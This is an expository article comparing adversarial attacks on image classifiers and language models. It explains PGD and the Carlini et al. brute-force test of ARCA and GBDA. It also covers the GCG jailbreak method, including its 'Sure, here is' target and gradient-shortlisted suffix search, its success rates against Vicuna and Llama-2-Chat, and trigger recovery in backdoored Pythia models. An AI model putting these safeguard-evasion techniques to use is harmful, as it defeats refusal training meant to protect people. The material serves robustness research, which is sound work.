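# How Input Discreteness Shapes Adversarial Robustness in Language Models Compared with Vision

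## Why pixels and tokens are attacked differently

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning model fail in a specified way. Researchers came to know the problem through image classifiers. Around 2013, they found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier pick the wrong class with high confidence. In language models, some strings elicit output that developers trained the model to refuse. An image reaches a classifier as a grid of brightness values, and an attacker can change each value slightly. Text reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, and replacing one token with another is never a small change.

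Whether this makes language models safer depends on whether "safer" refers to robustness or to difficulty of attack. A model is robust if few or none of the inputs available to the attacker cause the failure. It is difficult to attack if finding such an input, where one exists, takes a lot of computation or many queries to the model.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed training image classifiers so that no adversarial examples exist, or at least so that an attacker "cannot find them easily". They compared the weaker aim to cryptography, where security assumes an opponent with limited computing time. An attacker could find a cipher's key by a lucky guess, but the cipher is secure because guessing takes too long. A language model could in principle be safe in the same way, even if it had many adversarial strings,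 as long as attackers couldn't find them with the computing time they had. A better search algorithm would then remove the protection without any change to the model.

### How attackers change an image

An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can compute how each pixel value affects the error. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights θ does worse on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Developers use the same calculus to train the model, except that they hold the image fixed and adjust the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step:

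x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function reduces each pixel value's gradient to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Attackers usually set ε to a few 255ths of the brightness range.

Such a faint change can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. A gradient-sign step changes each input by at most ε but shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. Random noise of equal size is far less harmful because its effects mostly cancel, and training on it gives little protection for the same reason. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack produced an error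 rate of 89.4%. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the rate between 86% and 90%. Adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating attacks against the model and trains on them, reduced it to 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) on pixels repeats the step and corrects it each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker takes a step of size α, smaller than ε, then applies the projection Π, which resets any value more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the resulting image and repeats the process. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, for example, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained against ten steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255, starting from a random point. The projection enforces the threat model, which defines what the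 attacker may change, what they know about the model and what counts as success.

Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much worse inputs than PGD does. If they are right, a failed PGD attack on pixels is fair evidence, though not proof, that there is little to find. In that case, how robust an image model is nearly matches how hard it is to attack, and researchers can estimate robustness by attacking.

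### How robust the best image classifiers are

Researchers report a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack. They usually measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench records the results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's main lists. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, the most robust model scores 93.6% without an attack and 75.28% under attack at ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the most robust model scores 78.80% without an attack and 62.12% under attack at the smaller bound of 4/255. Without an attack, the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so the most robust models are less accurate on unaltered images.

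The newest entries on that leaderboard date from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using larger models and more synthetic training images. This result is comparable with the leaderboard's 62.12% only if both used the same perturbation bound.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017 against their strongest attacks, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. Extrapolating from models of many sizes, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with more computation and data. From a small study, they estimated that people's accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed what the picture shows and the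 original label no longer fitted. Some of what the benchmark counts as failure is therefore not a model error, but models still fall short by the gap between about 75% and 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that closing this gap by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations.

These scores also apply only to perturbations within the bound. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%, and used an image generator to make pictures on which pairs of them disagreed. Sixty people judged the same pictures. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 85% of the time. On the pictures made so that it would disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people about half the time, which is chance for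 a choice between two classes.

### Tokens, embeddings and two kinds of prompt

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token is an entry in a finite vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) reports that vocabularies typically have 10,000 to several hundred thousand entries, and it uses models with about 50,000.

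A one-hot vector represents a token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's entry and 0 everywhere else. The model also has an embedding matrix W, with one row of real numbers for each token. The model's first step is to look up this row, which is called the token's embedding. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that the one-hot form is useful because multiplying the one-hot vector for token i by W gives exactly row i. Unlike a lookup, this multiplication has a derivative, so an attacker can compute a gradient for each of the 50,000 vocabulary entries at every position in the text.

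After the lookup, everything inside the model is continuous. Fort points out that an attacker who changes the vectors directly is in the same position as one who changes pixels. Research on these attacks therefore distinguishes hard prompts from soft prompts. A hard prompt consists of actual tokens, and anyone can type it. A soft prompt is a sequence of embedding vectors chosen freely from a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they need not match any of the 50,000 token vectors in the table. An attacker with black-box access, who sees only a model's inputs and outputs through an ordinary text interface, cannot submit a soft prompt.

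### Why a gradient at one token predicts poorly at another

Suppose an attacker wants to replace token j at some position by token i. Write Wᵢ and Wⱼ for the two embeddings and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now in place. The estimated effect of the swap is

L(after) − L(before) ≈ g · (Wᵢ − Wⱼ)

A prompt of 20 tokens has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token. A single gradient computation gives an estimate for each of them, whereas testing them all on the model would take about a million runs.

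The attacker measured the slope g only at Wⱼ, but the formula extends it in a straight line to Wᵢ. The loss is curved, and for smooth curvature the leading error grows with the square of the distance, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to it. The predicted change is therefore larger than the error over a short distance, but the error can exceed it over a long one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that make models malfunction, is one of the works that trace the weakness of token-swapping methods to this problem. It restricts its search to near neighbours because a linear approximation is most accurate close to the point where the slope is measured.

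PGD faces the same curvature, but handles it by taking a small step, whose size the attacker chooses, and then recomputing the gradient. An attacker swapping tokens can only move between points fixed by the vocabulary. There is no token a tenth of the way from "river" to "tax" where the attacker could recompute the gradient, so they must make the whole change using only the gradient at "river".

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found a concordance of 0.044 between the gradient's predicted ranking of candidate token swaps and their actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They traced the error to the distance between embeddings. They compared only candidates that the gradient had already shortlisted, so it may still help separate promising tokens from hopeless ones across the whole vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues found a similar weakness in a harmless setting, when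 they searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a language model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking. An attacker can still use such a gradient as a rough filter, but has to test many candidates on the model itself, and each test adds to the computation the attack requires.

### Pixels are integers too

Stored pixels are discrete, as tokens are, so discreteness alone does not explain why the two are attacked differently. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 whole numbers, and anything finer is lost when the file is saved. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in one case, the smallest possible change to these values was enough for an attack. A gradient-sign step with ε equal to the lowest bit of an 8-bit image changed the class that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.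 The attack did not need fractional values, and quantising pixels has accordingly failed as a defence.

Pixel values are ordered so that neighbouring values resemble each other. Brightness 121 looks almost the same as 120 to a person, and it produces almost the same response in the first layer of a network. Token numbers are only labels, so token 121 has no such relation to token 120. Embeddings do give tokens some geometry, and some words have close neighbours there, but the nearest token can still be far away and can mean something else.

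*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum post on adversarial images, puts the typical straight-line distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 12. An attacker can cover that distance in ten steps or a hundred, and every step produces a valid image. Any picture can also be faded gradually into any other, which is not possible with text.

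### Counting the choices

The two input spaces also differ greatly in size. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 options, or log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, which gives about 615,000 bits for the whole image. Values near black or white have fewer options. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so 20 tokens carry about 312 bits.

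| What the attacker controls | Positions | Options at each | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, up to ±8 levels | 150,528 | 17 | about 615,000 |
| Image, up to ±1 level | 150,528 | 3 | about 239,000 |
| Text of 20 free tokens | 20 | 50,000 | about 312 |

A text would need about 39,000 freely chosen tokens to have as many possible versions as the barely altered image. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar count, but with no limit on how much the image can change. It compares about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images with 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary, and cites the gap as one reason why attacks through text are harder.

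Text attacks may be harder to carry out, but the number of possible strings gives no reason to think that such attacks are rare. There are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens. If only one in 10⁶⁰ of them caused a given failure, there would still be 10³⁴ adversarial strings. The model would not be robust in any useful sense, but an attacker who drew strings at random would never find an adversarial one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how often adversarial strings occur and whether some method finds them faster than chance.

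### Two different contests

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack produces the failure, as judged by some stated criterion. Rates from vision and language research are not directly comparable because the two fields usually test attacks under different rules.

In the standard image contest, the attacker receives a picture with a known label and may alter each value by at most ε. The bound is meant to keep the right answer the same, so if the picture showed a horse before, any other label is a mistake. The tenth of cases in which people changed their minds suggests that ε is only a stand-in for "looks the same". *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a program can search for inputs with a high loss, but only a person can judge whether one looks normal.

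An attacker targeting a language model can usually write anything. Often the attacker keeps the request fixed and adds tokens of their choice, which may be gibberish. The change does not have to go unnoticed. The attack succeeds if the model does a particular thing, such as complying with a request it would otherwise refuse, as judged by a person, another model or a simple search for key phrases. Some earlier research on text classifiers tried to copy the rules for image attacks by allowing only swaps that preserve the meaning. Closeness is much harder to define for text than for images, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

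So a high success rate against a language model and a moderate one against a robust classifier could simply reflect the freedom the attacker had. Removing the bound from the image contest would make it trivial: the attacker could paste in a picture of something else. The targets differ in difficulty too. An ImageNet classifier fails if it gives any of 999 wrong labels, while a text attack commonly aims at one kind of output among an astronomical number of possible continuations. (Fort suspects that classifiers are vulnerable precisely because their inputs have so many more dimensions than their outputs.)

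An attack's success rate depends on how it is calculated. The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench misclassifies 38% of images under attack, but it misclassifies 21% even without an attack. Of the images it had classified correctly, the attacks caused errors on about 21%. Either the 38% or this last figure could be reported as the attack's success rate. For text attacks, the rate also depends on choices such as how many attempts count as one case and how strict the judge is.

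A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness in vision than in language. PGD on pixels tends to reach much the same loss from many starting points, whereas an attack on tokens may fail just because its search was poorly guided.

A fairer comparison keeps the model and the goal the same and varies only the kind of input. Qi and colleagues came close to this with language models that also accept images, including MiniGPT-4, in which an image takes the place of 32 tokens. They ran PGD on the pixels and searched for 32 text tokens that served the same goal, using the same loss and 5,000 iterations for each. They put no limit on how strange the text could look, to make the text attack as strong as possible. The text search took roughly 12 times as much computation. Because both searches ran for a fixed number of iterations, this ratio compares computation per iteration, and the ratio per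 successful attack could be higher or lower.

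## The 2023 brute-force test of early text attacks

In the first half of 2023, automated text attacks mostly failed against chat models that developers had trained to avoid harmful output. Either the training had made the models robust, or the attacks were poor at searching for inputs that would work. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two of the leading attacks and then built a test to find out whether the attacks' failures were evidence of robustness.

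### How ARCA searches

The stronger of the two attacks was autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA), which Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. ARCA changes one token at a time while holding the others fixed. At each position, it uses a quick approximation to rank every token in the vocabulary, runs the model on only the few highest-ranked tokens and keeps the best one. It cycles through the positions in the prompt until the model produces the target text or the search reaches its limit.

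The estimate comes from gradients. Because a slope measured at one token predicts poorly at another, ARCA measures it at k tokens drawn at random and averages the results:

score(i) = Wᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Here Wᵢ is the embedding of candidate token i, and each g is the gradient of the target's log-probability with one of the random tokens in place. The average gives a rough description of the whole vocabulary rather than an exact description of one point.

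Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, an older attack that uses only the gradient at the current token, and with GBDA, which optimises a weighted mixture of tokens and converts it to text at the end. Each attack searched for a prompt that would make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produce a toxic phrase of three tokens. ARCA succeeded in 58% of attempts, AutoPrompt in 29% and GBDA in 4%. Jones and colleagues calculated these rates only over phrases that at least one run of one attack had reached, because there may be phrases that no prompt can produce. A weakness of this method is that it also excludes any phrase that all three attacks missed, even if a working prompt exists.

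### The attacks on chat models

Jones and colleagues let the attacker write everything up to the target phrase. In a chat application, the attacker has less control, because the software adds fixed markers that show whose turn it is. Carlini and colleagues therefore allowed changes only inside the user's message, so the marker that opens the model's turn always came between the attacker's tokens and the model's output.

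The attacker could use up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. The surrounding conversations were harmless and came from Open Assistant, a public dataset. The targets were toxic phrases of one to three tokens, and an attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the output. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a given prompt always led to the same output.

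| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna, the only one of the three models with safety training, looked robust. Even the 8% attack success rate against it may be an overestimate, because success was judged by a simple word search. Carlini and colleagues found a few outputs that met this criterion but weren't really harmful, including one with a swear word followed by a remark that it was a joke.

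LLaMA's scores are a reason to doubt that safety training explains the result. ARCA succeeded against LLaMA in 61% of cases when its tokens came after the question, but in only 2% when they came before it. LLaMA had no safety training, so something else must account for the 2%. The most likely cause is that ARCA is bad at steering a model when its tokens are far from the output, which could also explain some of Vicuna's apparent robustness.

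### Testing an attack on cases with known solutions

Researchers working on image classifiers had already met this problem, because they often judged defences by attacks that later proved too weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed first testing the attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. They replaced the last layer of a defended classifier and, for each test image, trained the new layer to distinguish slightly altered copies from copies altered by the full amount the threat model allows. If the new layer separated the two groups perfectly, every copy in the fully altered group was an adversarial example within the bound. An attack that found none had failed, since adversarial examples were known to exist.

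For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation scored below the 95% pass mark. One attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of cases. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a software error, corrected it and gave PGD 75 steps on the pixels instead of 20. The repaired attack scored 100% on the test and, against the real defence, cut robust accuracy from the published 60% to at most 1%.

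Zimmermann and colleagues cautioned that a reliable evaluation must pass such a test, but passing does not prove that an evaluation is reliable. Two faulty evaluations did pass. Failing shows that an evaluation is unreliable, but it does not show that the defence is weak. A test can also be so hard that a good attack fails it, so they recommended adjusting the difficulty and comparing each attack with random guessing.

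Exhaustive search is another way to obtain known solutions. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) let an image vary in only one to six directions, few enough to check a grid of points across the whole allowed region. They then ran PGD in the same region. On an undefended classifier, PGD with ten restarts found an adversarial example for every image where any method had found one. On a classifier with a defence that disrupts gradients, it found one for 86% of such images. PGD on pixels therefore passes a brute-force test when nothing obstructs its gradients, at least in these small regions.

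### Prompts that brute force had already found

Carlini and colleagues applied the exhaustive approach to text. They ended each prompt with a fragment of a Wikipedia article and varied the token sequence in front of it. They tried every possible sequence of a given length where they could, and otherwise drew a million at random. For each sequence, they recorded what GPT-2 produced next.

After "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if an opening bracket comes just before "Barack", the next token may be a closing bracket instead. Carlini and colleagues picked fragments with few possible continuations and made the rarest one the target. The attack then had to find a sequence that produced this target, though not necessarily the one brute force had found.

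The researchers chose targets that GPT-2 would produce for about one in a million of the attacker's possible token sequences. They built eight sets of cases, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and the targets varied in length, and averaged the results. A working sequence is hard to guess at that rate, but many exist. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, of which some 2,500 would work. With 20 tokens, about 10⁸⁸ would work. GPT-2 is not robust in these cases, so the test measures only whether an attack can find one of the many inputs that work.

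| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, since Carlini and colleagues kept only the cases it had solved. Every failure by ARCA or GBDA is therefore a failure of the attack, whereas in an ordinary evaluation the target might have been out of reach. ARCA's score of 11% means that it missed an existing solution in nearly nine cases out of ten. This does not show that ARCA is inefficient, because brute force may have used far more computation, with up to a million runs of the model for each fragment. But since ARCA can fail when adversarial prompts exist, its failure on Vicuna is only weak evidence that Vicuna has none.

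The 11.1% is not an estimate of the share of Vicuna's failures that ARCA would find. The brute-force cases were evidently harder than an earlier test on GPT-2 itself, in which ARCA reached 84% with toxic phrases as targets. In the brute-force cases, the attacker had at most 20 tokens instead of 30, and the targets were continuations that the fixed text made unlikely. Having fewer tokens cannot fully explain the lower rate, because ARCA still failed in most cases with ten times as many.

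### The conjecture and its support

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could make aligned models, which are trained to be helpful and harmless, produce harmful output. Their reasons were that existing attacks missed solutions known to exist and that attacks through images already made similar language models produce toxic text. The image result is stronger evidence for the conjecture, because showing that an attack is weak only removes a reason to believe that Vicuna was robust, without providing evidence that it was fragile.

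The brute-force search used GPT-2 and targeted harmless tokens such as a closing bracket, so it never made a safety-trained model fail. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They argued that attacks which fail on such an easy model are unlikely to succeed on an aligned one. This inference is reasonable, and ARCA's drop from 84% on GPT-2 to 8% on Vicuna is consistent with it. But it doesn't establish how common adversarial prompts are in an aligned model. If safety training makes them much rarer than one in a million, brute force will not find any, and nobody can build the test this way.

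A stronger attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appeared later in 2023. It uses gradients to propose token replacements, tests them on the model and keeps the best. In the talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini presented GCG as succeeding against Vicuna and LLaMA-2 Chat, another safety-trained model, so the conjecture was right. Each successful GCG prompt also proves that a solution exists, which makes it a new test case for other attacks on the same model. These cases favour the kinds of prompts GCG is good at finding, a bias that brute force avoids.

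### Later tests with known solutions

The talk gives GCG's results for the two chat models but not for the GPT-2 cases, where its score appears to be unpublished. GCG has passed a different test in which solutions were guaranteed to exist. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge secretly trained Pythia language models to produce 100 malicious strings. Each string had ten triggers, which are prompts that make the model produce it. Contestants knew all the strings but had the triggers for only 20, and had to find prompts for the other 80 (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

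Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their team produced all the strings with GCG, although the organisers had trained the models to resist such searches. The team cut the average time per string from 120 seconds to 17 by changing GCG's settings. They also gave it a new objective that concentrates on the least likely token of the target.

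This test was easier for the attacker than the GPT-2 test because the attacker wrote the whole prompt, with no fixed text between it and the output, and the models had been trained to produce the targets. The training also seems to have linked the target strings somehow. When Straznickas and colleagues used GCG to search for one string's trigger, starting from a known trigger for an unrelated string, it sometimes succeeded in one to three steps.

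Almost none of the prompts that contestants found were the planted triggers. The organisers scored how closely the submitted prompts resembled those triggers, and no team got above 17%, compared with about 14% to 16% for random text. The models evidently had many working prompts besides the planted ones. Straznickas and colleagues also started GCG from the planted triggers on one of the models, and in about two-thirds of cases it found a change that made the target string more likely. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast for its best GCG run, which scored 0.987 for producing the target strings and 0.167 for matching the triggers. The paper suggests that the gap widens in larger models but does not test this.

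Attackers can also work without gradients. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, took real exchanges with chatbots and searched for any input at least as likely as the original to produce the same output. The original input guarantees that a solution exists. Starting from random text, their searches succeeded in 27% to 42% of cases after almost six hours. Starting from a copy of the desired output succeeded in 86% of cases before any search and 99% after it, because models readily repeat what they are given. Jones and colleagues had ruled out this shortcut by barring the prompt from sharing any token with the target. Without such a rule, a high score on a test with known solutions may be weak evidence of an attack's ability to search.

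A stricter test is to recover the original input. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) fed random sequences of one to ten tokens to a small model with 33 million parameters. They gave each attack the model's scores for every possible next token, which in practice identify a single input. ARCA recovered 10.1% of the inputs and GCG 11.8%, in roughly the same computing time. SODA, a new method that works on weighted mixtures of tokens, recovered 79.5%. All three had to find actual tokens in the same vocabulary, so a better search could have found most of the inputs that ARCA and GCG missed.

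When the attacks were given only 25 tokens of output text, SODA's rate fell to 3.6%, GCG's to 1.7% and ARCA's to 1.6%. These figures are harder to interpret because different inputs can produce the same text, and an attack gets no credit for finding an input other than the original. SODA also recovers fewer inputs as they get longer, even with the full scores. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered every one-token input, 42.4% of five-token inputs and no nine-token inputs.

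## Gradient-guided search over tokens

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that succeeded against Vicuna where ARCA had mostly failed, combines ideas from the previous six years of research. The central idea was first used to fool text classifiers, and one refinement came from work unrelated to attacks.

### From single characters to whole prompts

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character and assigns each to one of four topics. They wanted to find the single replacement that would raise the classifier's loss the most, and used the linear estimate of a swap's effect to find it. In one-hot form, the estimate for replacing character a with character b is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

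∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The estimates take one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. HotFlip combines several replacements using beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the article and computes new gradients for each before the next change.

The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters. For more than 90% of articles, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. The changes hardly affected people, whose median accuracy on the same task fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

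For word-level attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between similar words of the same grammatical type, to preserve the meaning. One or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. That low rate reflects the strict rules at least as much as any robustness in the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues also expected small changes to cause more errors in a character-level model, because it computes an embedding for any string, including misspellings, and so fills its embedding space more densely than a model with a fixed word list.

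HotFlip needs a new search for every article. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) instead searched for a short sequence of tokens that causes the same failure whatever text it accompanies. The method averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses HotFlip's linear estimate to propose replacement tokens, and compares the leading candidates by their actual loss on the batch. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other triggers made GPT-2 produce racist text after harmless inputs. Wallace and colleagues also tried a version of PGD adapted to tokens, but the linear estimate converged faster.

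Some triggers worked because the models had learned crude shortcuts. In a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of true entailments as contradictions. Biases in its training data linked such words to contradiction.

The refinement from outside attack research is *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which studied what language models already know. It searched for prompts that would make a model perform a task without further training. At each step, the gradient shortlists the k most promising tokens for one position, and the model then runs once on each to find the one that works best. With a prompt found this way, the language model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a manually written prompt.

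### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix.

The search needs a number to minimise, but a harmful answer can take many forms. GCG therefore specifies only how the answer should begin, with an affirmative phrase that repeats the request. For a request to write a limerick, the target would be "Sure, here is a limerick". If t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target and x is the whole input including the suffix, the loss is

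L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x)

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its response with exactly the target words. The method relies on the model continuing as it began, a tendency Carlini and colleagues had also observed. Zou and colleagues included the request in the target because aiming for "Sure" alone could produce a suffix that replaces the request with one for a joke.

The search then repeats four steps:

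1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions. A single backward pass gives 20 lists of numbers, each as long as the vocabulary.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative values, which are the ones predicted to lower the loss most. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random. For each, make a copy of the prompt with that one token replaced, and run the model on the copy to measure its actual loss.
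4. Adopt the copy with the lowest loss and start again.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each round tests about one in 2,000 of the possible single-token changes. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then adopts the tested swap with the lowest measured loss. A poor gradient ranking therefore wastes tests but doesn't directly cause a bad choice. The loss can still rise from one round to the next, because GCG adopts the best tested swap even if the current prompt has a lower loss.

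GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all 20 positions.

Zou and colleagues also used a version of the search to find one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the gradients and losses over all the requests included so far, and adds another request once the current suffix works on the earlier ones.

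### A ranking that is exactly wrong

A small example shows how the gradient can mislead the search. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, u and v, and that the loss at one position is

L(u, v) = (u − 2)² + v²

The current token lies at (0, 0), where the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−4, 0). The gradient therefore predicts that moving to a token at (u, v) will change the loss by −4u. Three other tokens are available:

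| Token | Embedding | Distance from current token | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| B | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | −8 | −1.75 |
| C | (4, 0) | 4 | −16 | 0 |

The gradient predicts the order C, B, A, but the actual order is A, B, C. Token A is the nearest and lowers the loss most. Token B is off to one side, but the gradient does not reflect this because the loss is flat in that direction at the starting point. Token C lies in exactly the right direction but overshoots the minimum, so the loss there is as high as at the starting point.

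Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, criticise GCG for the kind of error that affects token B. Write Δ for the displacement from the current embedding to the candidate's, and φ for the angle between Δ and the direction of steepest descent. The predicted fall in the loss is

−g · Δ = ‖g‖ · ‖Δ‖ · cos φ

The length of the gradient, ‖g‖, is the same for every candidate at a position, so the ranking depends on distance multiplied by alignment. A less aligned token can therefore outrank a better-aligned one if it is far enough away. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens with the best alignment (the highest cos φ), then samples from these with a preference for larger predicted falls in loss.

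In the example, this would remove B, whose cosine is 0.8, and keep A and C, which both have a cosine of 1. It would then favour C, even though C gives no improvement. The correction addresses direction but not overshooting. Overshooting is closer to the problem described in *Faster-GCG*, which traced ranking errors to the distance between embeddings. TAO-Attack still measures the actual loss of each sampled candidate, so it would choose A if A were in the batch.

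On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 100% for TAO-Attack and 54% for GCG. The new ranking cannot explain the whole difference, because TAO-Attack also changes the loss to penalise refusals and answers that only look compliant. I-GCG, an earlier variant of GCG, also reached 100% in the same comparison, although it ranks tokens as GCG does. It varies the target phrase, can replace several tokens at once and starts harder searches from suffixes that worked on easier requests.

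Other variants also keep the ranking unchanged. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) runs the basic search several times briefly, then selects which of the resulting suffixes to continue. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, which removes the backward pass but not the candidate tests that make up most of GCG's computation.

### What GCG achieved on Vicuna and Llama-2

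Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to output an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens. In the second, it had to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. For requests, they either optimised a separate suffix for each one or optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. They gave AutoPrompt the same number of model runs as GCG.

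| Model and attack | Exact strings | Requests, one suffix each | New requests, one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GBDA, which had done badly in the brute-force test, produced none of the exact strings on either model. The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG is more surprising, since both use the same gradient. It seems to arise because GCG spreads its tests over all positions, perhaps making it less likely to spend a whole round on a position where no swap helps. The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage, because with a shortlist of 256 tokens and only one position to change, a batch of 512 contains at most 256 different prompts.

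A full GCG run takes 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 forward passes, plus 500 backward passes. PGD on pixels would need only 500 gradient computations for the same number of steps. Optimizing a shared suffix takes even more computation, because GCG has to test each candidate on every request included so far. Once all 25 requests are included, each round takes 12,800 forward passes.

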